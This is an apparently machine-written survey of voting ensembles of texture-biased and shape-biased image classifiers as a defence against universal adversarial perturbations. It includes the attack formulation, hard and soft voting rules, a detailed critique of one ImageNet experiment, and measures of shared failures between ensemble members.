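# Voting Ensembles of Differently Biased Classifiers Against Universal Adversarial Attacks: Hard and Soft Voting, Abstention and Clean Accuracy

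## Universal perturbations, model biases and voting rules

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel a large share of the images it is added to. One proposed defence replaces the single classifier with an ensemble of several classifiers, called members, that rely on different features of an image, and uses a rule to combine their outputs into one label. This defence is part of the wider study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Most of the core experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used networks that are now old, though papers from 2025 and 2026 have revisited parts of the question.

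### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers. For the ImageNet networks in this literature the grid is usually 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, every value between 0 and 255. The classifier returns one raw score, or logit, for each of $C$ classes. ImageNet, the benchmark behind most of the experiments, has 1,000 classes. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

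$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label, although the formula doesn't guarantee that a classifier is right nine times in ten when its output is 0.9. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class $y$. This loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without bound as $p_y$ approaches zero. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same loss.

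An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$ so that the classifier mislabels $x+\delta$. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value any entry of $\delta$ may have, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ out of 255, the usual setting for universal perturbations, no colour value changes by more than 4% of its range, and people barely notice the change. The value of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only with its pixel scale, since the same limit is about 0.039 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

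### One pattern for every image

In an ordinary adversarial attack, the attacker needs each image in hand and solves a new optimisation problem for it. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each new input. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen describe a physical version of this threat, a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens that puts the same pattern on every picture.

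The existence of such patterns was a surprise. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one pattern for each of six ImageNet networks from 10,000 training images, then added it to 50,000 images not used to compute it. At a limit of 10, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of those images. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

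Random noise is much less effective than a universal pattern of the same size. In a test on the network CaffeNet that limited the pattern's Euclidean length instead of its largest entry, the universal pattern fooled the classifier on 85% of images, while random patterns of the same length fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the gap to the geometry of the classifier's decision boundary. They found the shortest direction across the boundary for each image, and these directions lay mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. If the boundaries near two images, such as a cat and a truck, are roughly parallel, the same pattern can move both images across. A random vector from that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images.

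The attacker pays for this convenience with a larger perturbation. On ImageNet, according to Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, per-input attacks often need only $\varepsilon = 2$ to degrade an ordinary classifier badly, where universal ones use 10. Mummadi and colleagues give the exact relation between the two threats in terms of expected loss:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[L(x,y)]}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\delta,y)]}_{\text{universal}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta(x),y)\Big]}_{\text{per input}}$$

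The left inequality holds because the all-zero pattern is permitted. The right one holds because a per-input attacker can use the same pattern every time. So a classifier that withstands per-input attacks at some limit also withstands universal ones at that limit. This helps less in practice, because the limits people study differ by a factor of five, and Shafahi and colleagues considered it infeasible to train ImageNet models against per-input attacks at limits as large as 10.

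### Computing the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns image by image. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they computed the smallest extra push that would take that image across the decision boundary, added the push to the pattern, and shrank the result back to the permitted size. This is slow and carries no guarantee of converging. Later work mostly treats the task as a plain optimisation problem, in the form that Shafahi and colleagues gave it:

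$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

There are $N$ images and a single $\delta$. (Dividing by $N$ makes no difference to the best pattern, so some papers simply sum the losses.) A typical solver runs as follows:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$ or a small random pattern.
2. Take a batch of images, add $\delta$ to each, and compute the gradient $g$ of the average loss with respect to $\delta$.
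3. Step uphill, for instance $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ with step size $\alpha$.
4. Cut every entry of $\delta$ back to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Go on to the next batch, and make several passes over the data.

Because cross-entropy has no upper bound, the solver can raise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong on a few images while the rest stay correctly classified. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at a constant. Mummadi and colleagues use a cap of $-\log 0.2$, so pushing the probability of the true class below 0.2 does not raise the loss further.

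The choice of optimiser also affects how much an attack lowers accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an undefended network with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, at $\varepsilon = 8$. Plain stochastic gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.56%, while three other update rules, with the same objective and limit, reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Testing with only the first method would have overestimated the network's robustness.

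Universal attacks have since extended beyond classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists extensions to object detection and semantic segmentation, and *LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations against models that answer questions about several images at once. Nearly all the voting experiments, however, test classification.

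### Counting errors and naming attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack. The fooling rate is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong once the pattern is applied, as in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead counted changed labels, whether or not the original label was right. A network with 76% clean accuracy therefore has a fooling rate of 24% by the first definition before any attack, and of zero by the second. By the first definition, fooling rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% for any classifier that always gives a label.

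Worst-case accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy over all the attacks that an evaluator tried. It is an upper limit on the true worst case, since a better attack may exist. There is a subtlety about what "lowest" ranges over. Write $f(a(x)) = 1$ if the classifier labels $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)) \;\ge\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a} f(a(x))$$

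*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the right-hand side, where the evaluator picks the most damaging attack separately for each image. The left-hand side fits the definition of universal perturbations better, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a lens has to use the same pattern for every image. The right-hand side describes a stronger attacker who has a set of patterns and chooses among them after seeing each image.

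In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern on the model under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on one model and uses it on another. Universal patterns transfer rather well. In the 2016 experiments, VGG-19's pattern changed more than half the labels of each of the other five networks. GoogLeNet's pattern transferred less well, changing 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet itself but between 39% and 46% on the others. A pattern computed on one member of an ensemble is a white-box attack on that member but a transfer attack on the other members, so it is not a white-box attack on the ensemble as a whole.

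An adaptive attack targets the whole ensemble. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, including the voting rule. This is the standard that matters, and defences have a poor record against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. A frequent reason for false confidence is gradient masking, where a defence looks robust only because its gradients don't help the attacker's optimiser. Hard voting is prone to this problem because a count of votes is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The averaged probabilities in soft voting give the attacker useful gradients, and Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive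 models*, note that later attacks defeated several earlier ensembles of that kind.

The main alternative to voting is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, Shafahi and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under universal perturbations from 9.2% to 91.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. At least on small images, this is the result an ensemble has to match.

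### Texture and shape

An ensemble of near-identical networks would presumably fail all at once, so the defence depends on members with different inductive biases. An inductive bias is the kind of feature or solution that a model's architecture, data and training lead it to prefer. The best-known example in vision is texture against shape, from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, builds up its output from filters that slide over small regions of the image.)

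The cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues uses images whose shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the surface statistics of another, and showed them to people and four standard CNNs. Shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. Other answers are not counted. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

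The same group then tested whether the architecture or the data was responsible. They created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that surface texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the bias must come largely from the training data. An ensemble can therefore get differently biased members by training the same network on different data.

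The standard ResNet-50 placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylised ones. The version trained on stylised images did so for 79.0% of stylised images and 82.6% of ordinary ones. However, its first guess was correct for only 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet images, against 76.13% for the standard network. Training on both datasets recovered most of that loss, reaching 74.59%.

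More recent work casts doubt on the labels "texture" and "shape". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the ratio ignores how often a network recognises either cue, so a network with 8% shape and 2% texture matches gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any of the 1,000 classes, the networks matched the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. The well-known bias percentages exclude the remaining answers, roughly three in four, which matched neither cue.

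Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when the image was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shape. They concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that shuffling may destroy more of what distinguishes the classes. They estimated that damage separately and compared blurring with shape distortion at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested then lost more accuracy to blurring, which again pointed to greater reliance on texture. But they also replaced the shuffling with a smoother warping of the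 image, so matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal.

This dispute matters little for voting, because the defence needs members that use different features, whether or not "texture" is the right name for what one of them uses. The drop from 92.9% to 16.4% is good evidence that the two training sets favour different features. A shape-bias score cannot show whether members that use different features also have different weak points.

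### Turning several outputs into one label

The ensemble has $M$ members and $C$ classes. Member $m$ has logits $z_{m,c}(x)$ and probabilities $p_m(c\mid x)$, and votes for its most probable class. Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of members that vote for $c$.

**Hard voting** counts votes and ignores how confident each member is:

$$\hat y_{\text{hard}}(x) = c \quad\text{if}\quad n_c(x) > M/2$$

Under the majority rule, a class needs more than half the votes to win, and the ensemble abstains, giving no label, if no class gets them. Under plurality, the class with the most votes wins even if it has fewer than half, and under unanimity a class needs every vote ($n_c = M$). If five members split their votes 2, 1, 1 and 1, plurality produces a label and majority does not. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) remark in *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* that people confuse plurality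 with majority. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for example, describes majority voting as choosing the class with the most votes, but gives a formula that requires more than half. The difference can matter for clean accuracy, which was 79.93% under plurality and 74.88% under majority for one of Wu and colleagues' four-member ImageNet ensembles.

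**Soft voting** averages the probabilities:

$$\hat y_{\text{soft}}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c\mid x)$$

**Logit summing** adds the raw scores before any softmax:

$$\hat y_{\text{logit}}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{m,c}(x)$$

Soft voting averages the members' probabilities, whereas summing their logits ranks classes by the product of those probabilities, because $\log p_m(c\mid x)$ equals $z_{m,c}(x)$ minus a term that is the same for every class. *ANDHRA Bandersnatch* (2024) lists the product rule under its older name, product of experts. In a product, one member with a probability near zero can almost rule out a class, whereas in an average that member just adds very little to the class's score. Attackers also sum logits. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) fuses the logits of several models to compute one perturbation against all of them.

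A small invented example shows all three rules disagreeing about the same image:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Member 2 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Member 3 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Votes | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Average probability | 0.32 | **0.35** | 0.32 |
| Softmax of summed logits | 0.14 | 0.21 | **0.65** |

Hard voting gives cat because members 1 and 2, each only modestly confident, outvote the confident member 3. Soft voting gives dog solely because of member 3's high confidence. Logit summing gives fox, which no member ranks first. Fox beats cat because members 1 and 2 rate it almost as high as cat, and member 3 rates it five times as high. Fox beats dog because summing logits in effect multiplies the members' ratings, and dog has two very low ratings while fox has only one.

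Suppose three members rely on different features, and an attacker computes a pattern that fools one of them. If the pattern disturbs features that the other two hardly use, those two should still agree on the right label and outvote the third. If the pattern fools two members, a hard vote returns a wrong label only if both choose the same wrong class; otherwise the ensemble abstains. The ensemble may not abstain reliably, though, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal patterns send most images to a few dominant labels, and two members might share one. Co and colleagues tested the scheme with texture-biased and shape-biased networks and found some gain in worst-case accuracy, but their attacker computed each pattern on a single model, which a real attacker need not do.

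## The reference experiment: texture-biased and shape-biased ImageNet models

Co and colleagues, from Imperial College London and the company DataSpartan, first posted their experiment in November 2019 and presented it at the image-processing conference ICIP in September 2021. They took several ResNet-50 networks trained on different data, computed a universal perturbation on each, and combined three of the networks by voting. Soft voting reached a worst-case accuracy of 20.37%, against 8.33% for the best single member, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The comparison favours the ensemble because each single network was tested against a perturbation computed specifically for it, while the ensemble was not.

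### Four copies of one network

All four networks come from Geirhos and colleagues. They took the standard ImageNet network unchanged from the PyTorch library, trained the other three and released the weights. Co and colleagues named each network after its training data, using IN for ImageNet and SIN for Stylized-ImageNet. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Name | Further training of a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) |
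|---|---|---|
| IN | None | 76.13 |
| SIN | 60 epochs on Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18 |
| SIN+IN | 45 epochs on both datasets together | 74.59 |
| SIN+2IN | As SIN+IN, then 60 epochs on ImageNet alone | 76.72 |

Co and colleagues describe SIN as trained only on stylised images. But Geirhos and colleagues say in their appendix that they always started from ImageNet weights, because this worked better than starting from scratch. So the three voting members all derive from the same ImageNet-trained network. They may well share more weaknesses than three separately trained networks would, though neither group measured this.

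Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Training on both datasets lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, but training on stylised images alone didn't help (SIN scored 77.3). They attributed the improvement to the network's greater reliance on shape, which survives noise better than texture does. These corruptions aren't designed to fool a classifier, and Co and colleagues wanted to know whether the benefit extends to a pattern that an attacker has optimised.

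### Computing the patterns

Co and colleagues computed the patterns with stochastic gradient steps over batches of images, at limits from ε = 2 to ε = 12 out of 255, and used ε = 10 for their main results. The five-page paper omits the step size and the number of passes over the data, so repeating the attack exactly requires the group's released code. The paper also prints the gradient update with a minus sign, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. This must be a slip, given how well the attack worked.

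The experiment used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images both to compute each pattern and to measure its effect. Results on the data used for fitting look better than results on new data, so the attack looks slightly too strong and the accuracies under attack are, if anything, a bit too low. The overlap would also lower the accuracy of the network a pattern came from more than that of the other networks, which slightly favors the ensemble in the final comparison. The effect is probably small, because a pattern has 150,528 adjustable values but has to work on 50,000 images at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reached similar fooling rates on new images with patterns computed from only 10,000.

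### Reading the fooling rates

These are the fooling rates at ε = 10 for the three networks that later vote, in per cent:

| Pattern computed on | Tested on IN | Tested on SIN | Tested on SIN+IN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN | **92.5** | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| SIN | 56.5 | **92.4** | 69.9 |
| SIN+IN | 86.9 | 70.0 | **91.7** |
| No pattern | 23.9 | 39.8 | 25.4 |

Each row is one attack and each column is one tested network. The bold diagonal shows the white-box attacks, and the off-diagonal cells show the transfer attacks. The last row is the error rate without any attack, which is 100 minus clean accuracy.

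On the diagonal, all three networks do about equally badly. SIN mislabels 92.4% of images under its own pattern and IN mislabels 92.5% under its own, so a shape bias gave SIN no protection from an attacker with access to it. Co and colleagues concluded that training on stylised images changes which features a network is vulnerable to without making it less vulnerable. In their January 2021 version they wrote that shape bias does "not necessarily" help against universal attacks. They dropped "necessarily" in the final version, although the results were identical. The earlier wording fits the results better because they come from one architecture and one attack algorithm.

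*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also relays other researchers' conclusion that shape bias has no clear causal link to robustness. Shape bias can be a by-product of robustness without causing it, and this seems to happen in adversarial training. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), such training turned texture-biased ImageNet networks into shape-biased ones.

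SIN looks much more robust off the diagonal. The IN pattern raises its error rate by only 8.5 points, from 39.8% to 48.3%. This is the best evidence in the experiment that differently trained networks have different weak points. The protection is lopsided, however, as the SIN pattern raises IN's error rate by 32.6 points, nearly four times as much. SIN's resistance also comes with the worst clean accuracy of the four, as Co and colleagues point out.

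The SIN+IN pattern is the problem for an ensemble of these networks. It causes errors on at least 70% of images for every network in the study, including two with other architectures, VGG-19 (78.9%) and DenseNet-121 (70.5%). Co and colleagues suggest that SIN+IN learned more general features because it trained equally on both datasets. If it relies on both kinds of feature, a pattern that fools it has to disturb both, and will then cause errors in other networks too. Removing SIN+IN from the ensemble wouldn't remove this threat, because its weights are public and an attacker could still use them to compute the pattern.

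VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 also complicate the idea that training data decides where the weak points are. VGG-19 learned from the same ImageNet pictures as IN, but its pattern causes errors on only 50.1% of images when tested on IN. The SIN pattern causes errors on 56.5%, although SIN has the same architecture as IN and started from ImageNet weights. By this measure, a change of architecture separated two networks slightly more than a change of training images did. (In the opposite direction the order changes: the IN pattern causes errors on 68.2% of images for VGG-19 and 48.3% for SIN.)

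### How fine-tuning brought the old weaknesses back

SIN+2IN has the highest clean accuracy of the four, which would make it an attractive ensemble member. It is SIN+IN trained for 60 more epochs on ordinary ImageNet. Under the IN pattern, SIN+IN misclassifies 63.3% of images, while SIN+2IN misclassifies 81.9%. The patterns computed on IN and SIN+2IN also look alike, and their fooling rates differ by at most about seven points on each of the six networks in the study.

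Co and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the network overfit to ImageNet, so that it stopped using the features it had learned from the mixture. They didn't test this directly. In ordinary photographs, texture predicts the class very well. Once the stylised images are gone, nothing in the training loss rewards keeping features that work without texture, and each update can strengthen whichever features lower the loss fastest. After 60 epochs, the network has largely returned to the solution that training on ImageNet alone tends to produce.

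The corruption scores of Geirhos and colleagues support this account. Training on both datasets had lowered the error score by 7.4 points, and fine-tuning then raised it by 4.5. So fine-tuning a member to recover some clean accuracy can destroy the difference that justified including it, and checking clean accuracy won't reveal the problem because clean accuracy goes up.

Co and colleagues left SIN+2IN out of the ensemble. (They write that every network exceeded a 90% fooling rate under its own pattern at ε = 10. Their matrix gives 88.2% for SIN+2IN, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.)

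### Patterns aimed at a chosen class

The patterns so far only had to cause errors of any kind. For each of IN, SIN and SIN+IN, Co and colleagues also computed 1,000 targeted patterns, one per ImageNet class, to make the model assign as many images as possible to that class. Most succeeded on between 50% and 70% of images. The patterns for "police van", for example, made IN assign 54.59% of all images to that class, SIN 68.05% and SIN+IN 41.09%. Targeted patterns were generally slightly less successful on SIN+IN than on the other two models.

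Targeted patterns matter for voting because a wrong majority needs two members to agree on the same wrong class. The patterns for a given class looked different on each network, which Co and colleagues took as a sign that an ensemble might work. But they didn't report how often a targeted pattern from one network sends images to the chosen class on another. A defender would need that number, because two patterns can look different to a person and still work on the same networks.

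### The vote

The ensemble consists of IN, SIN and SIN+IN, and Co and colleagues scored it with both hard and soft voting. Under either rule, it gives no label when there is no majority, but the paper doesn't define what that means for soft voting. They took the worst case over all the patterns they had generated at ε = 10.

| Accuracy (%) | IN | SIN | SIN+IN | Hard voting | Soft voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
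| Clean | **76.13** | 60.18 | 74.59 | 73.24 | 76.02 |
| Worst case | 7.50 | 7.65 | 8.33 | 17.25 | **20.37** |

On unattacked images, soft voting's accuracy is only 0.11 points below IN's, or 55 images out of 50,000, which is impressive given that one of the ensemble's three members is right just 60% of the time. Hard voting loses 2.89 points. Under attack, soft voting gains 12 points over the best single member and hard voting gains about 9, though the soft-voting ensemble still fails on four images out of five.

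Co and colleagues conclude that soft voting maintains clean accuracy "while greatly improving adversarial robustness to universal attacks" and call the approach a promising direction. Co was later less enthusiastic, describing the benefit of these ensembles as a "marginal improvement to robustness" in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks* (2022).

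The matrix of fooling rates helps to explain why the benefit is limited. Co and colleagues don't name the pattern that did the most damage to the ensemble, but it was probably the SIN+IN pattern. Subtracting its fooling rates from 100 gives accuracies of 13.1% for IN, 30.0% for SIN and 8.3% for SIN+IN, an average of 17%. The average is 27% under the SIN pattern and 32% under the IN pattern. If the SIN+IN pattern was the worst, hard voting could not have scored above 21.4%, the sum of the IN and SIN+IN accuracies, because a correct majority must include at least one of those two models.

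SIN alone gets 30.0% under that pattern, better than either ensemble. The table lists only 7.65% for SIN because that figure comes from a pattern computed on SIN itself. The ensemble was tested only on patterns computed on individual networks, never on one optimised against the combined vote. If SIN had been tested only on patterns from the other networks in the study, its worst result would have been 30.0%, almost ten points better than the ensemble's.

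The single networks' scores are still valid. An attacker who knows that the defender uses SIN will attack SIN, and 7.65% is a sensible estimate of SIN's score under that attack. But the ensemble's 20.37% comes from an easier test, in which the attacker knows about only one member at a time. The 12-point gain therefore reflects both the easier test and the effect of voting.

### What the results leave open

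Co and colleagues report accuracy for the ensembles but no abstention rates. Under hard voting at the worst pattern, 82.75% of images don't get the right label, either because the ensemble chose a wrong one or because all three members disagreed. The difference matters to anyone with a fallback, such as a human reviewer. The network weights are public, so someone could work out the split without training anything.

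The paper also reports no repeated runs. With 50,000 test images, the statistical error in an accuracy near 20% is about 0.2 points, so the choice of images doesn't explain soft voting's 3-point lead over hard voting. The lead could still depend on the run, because a different random start might produce a stronger pattern, and a second SIN model trained the same way might have slightly different weak points.

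The most important omission is a control ensemble of three ResNet-50s, all trained on ordinary ImageNet from different random starting weights and tested under the same conditions. If this ensemble had also reached 20%, the gain would have come from voting alone. If it had stayed near 8%, the case for mixing texture-biased and shape-biased models would be much stronger.

A later experiment comes close to this control, but on much smaller networks. *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, 2022) tested ensembles of up to nine networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The networks shared an architecture called LeNet and differed only through standard ensemble methods such as bagging, which trains each network on a different random sample of the same data. The researchers ran the attack from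 50 random seeds and kept the most successful pattern, which addresses the concern about single runs.

They compared these ensembles with Jacobian regularisation, which trains a single network to be less sensitive to small input changes by adding a penalty on the size of its Jacobian $J$ to the training loss. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output score with respect to each pixel. The table gives the best setting of each kind, judged by the mean of clean and attacked accuracy. Attacked accuracy is averaged over four attack limits from 10% to 25% of the pixel range, all far above the 4% used in the ImageNet experiment.

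| | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST attacked (%) | Fashion-MNIST clean (%) | Fashion-MNIST attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 99.1 | 31.9 | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 98.1 | 42.8 | 91.2 | 12.7 |
| One regularised network | 98.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 31.2 |
| Regularised ensemble | 97.8 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 43.2 |

On MNIST, an ensemble with no deliberate difference in bias gained 10.9 points under attack, about as much as the texture-and-shape ensemble gained on ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was only 0.6 points. Since voting among similar networks sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all, we can't tell from these results how much it would help on ImageNet. The 10.9-point figure also slightly overstates the benefit, because it comes from the best of several ensembles.

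In the same paper, Co and colleagues derive a reason why averaging should help. Suppose that the entries of every member's Jacobian are independent random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For $M$ members with equal weights, $C$ classes and $D$ input values, the expected squared size of the ensemble's Jacobian is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\|_F^2 = CD\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \mu^2\right)$$

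With more members, the part that varies from network to network averages out, and the common part $\mu^2$ stays. The weak step is the assumption that members are independent. If the same entry in two members has correlation $\rho$, the first term becomes $\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$, and adding members cannot bring it below $\rho\sigma^2$. The high transfer rates between ImageNet networks suggest that $\rho$ is well above zero. On this view, using differently biased members is an attempt to lower $\rho$, which extra copies of the same network can't do.

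Regularisation improved robustness far more than voting did in these tests. A single regularised network kept 74.2% accuracy on attacked MNIST images, against 42.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Co, Rego and Lupu report in *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations* up to four times more robustness while maintaining clean performance. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the single regularised network lost almost 12 points of clean accuracy. An ensemble of regularised networks recovered about five of those points and was also more robust.

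Other combinations of members could also be tested. Co and colleagues tried only one set of three, leaving out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 although they had measured transfer to and from both. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) uses a two-member version of the ensemble as a comparison for a single network that learns both cues. More strongly biased members have since become available. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) describes one ResNet-101 trained on stylised images and another trained on images cut into 28-by-28-pixel patches and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape and leaves the texture. The shuffled-patch networks were more accurate on ordinary images than those trained on stylised images. The texture-biased member of the 2021 ensemble was a standard ImageNet network, so a vote between networks trained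 to have opposite biases would be a sharper test of the idea.

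## Choosing members that fail on different inputs

Networks that rely on different features can still be fooled by the same pattern. In the reference experiment, the pattern computed on SIN+IN fooled every network. Anyone choosing members therefore has to measure shared failures directly. Most measurements come from per-input attacks on the small images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They are a reasonable guide to which kinds of difference between members help, but the percentages may not hold for universal perturbations on larger images.

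### The transfer matrix

The most direct measure is a transfer matrix like the ImageNet one. The builder attacks each member in turn and records how often the other members err. Raw error rates can mislead, though. A member like SIN, which already mislabels 40% of clean images, looks worse than it is, and a weak attack on one member makes all the others look safe. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, remove both effects by using a conditional probability. If $A_F$ is an attack computed on member $F$, its transfer rate to member $G$ is

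$$T(F \to G) = P\big[\,G(A_F(x)) \ne y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\ F(A_F(x)) \ne y\,\big]$$

The transfer rate counts only images that both members label correctly before the attack and on which the attack fools $F$. Suppose both members label 800 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools $F$ on 600 of those, and $G$ also mislabels 240 of the 600. The transfer rate is 240/600, or 40%. For a universal perturbation, $A_F(x)$ is $x + \delta_F$.

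Even an accurate matrix doesn't determine how often a vote will be right. Suppose a pattern fools member 1 on every image and members 2 and 3 on 40% of images each. The majority is then correct only when members 2 and 3 are both right. That happens on 60% of images if they err on the same images, but on only 20% if they err on entirely different ones. So when an attack always fools one of three members, the vote is more accurate if the other two fail together. Because the matrix is the same in both cases, the builder has to save every member's label for every attacked image and count the correct majorities.

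### The angle between two perturbations

Devvrit and colleagues tried a different measure. They ran the same attack on two models, starting from the same image, and compared the directions of the resulting perturbations:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta_i \cdot \delta_j}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|\delta_j\|}$$

They then averaged this over many images. A value of 1 means the two perturbations point the same way. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would nearly always give a value within 0.04 of zero.

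The test covered five kinds of adversarial training, each with a different training loss, and two models of each kind trained from different random starts. For two models with the same loss, the cosine averaged 0.44 under one attack and 0.36 under another, compared with 0.28 and 0.24 for two models with different losses. Changing the loss therefore makes models differ more than changing the random start does. Even so, the most different pairs, with cosines of around 0.2 or slightly below, are far more similar than they would be by chance.

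The exception was PGD, the oldest of the five methods. Two models trained with it had a cosine of only 0.24 with each other under the first attack, hardly higher than with the other kinds of model. Two models trained with TRADES, a later method, had a cosine of 0.49. Voting among three PGD models raised robust accuracy by about five points over a single model, compared with about three points for three TRADES models. This fits the idea that a smaller cosine means fewer shared failures, but there are only a few data points.

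This measure does not show whether either perturbation fools the other model. Two perturbations at right angles could each fool both models. The angle is useful for discarding near-duplicates with little computation, but the transfer matrix is better evidence. A builder using universal perturbations should first compute two on the same model to learn how much the cosine varies by chance.

### Counting the attacks that break a pool

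A transfer matrix looks at one attack at a time. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask instead how many different attacks it takes to break most of a pool of models. For a given image, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that the attacked version $x'$ fools. The systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) of a pool of $M$ models, at a coverage of $c$, is

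$$\mathrm{SAR}_c = \frac{1}{M}\min_V\Big\{|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V} C(x')\Big| \ge cM\Big\}$$

where $V$ is a set of attacked versions of that image within the perturbation limit. If no set reaches the coverage, SAR is 1 by definition.

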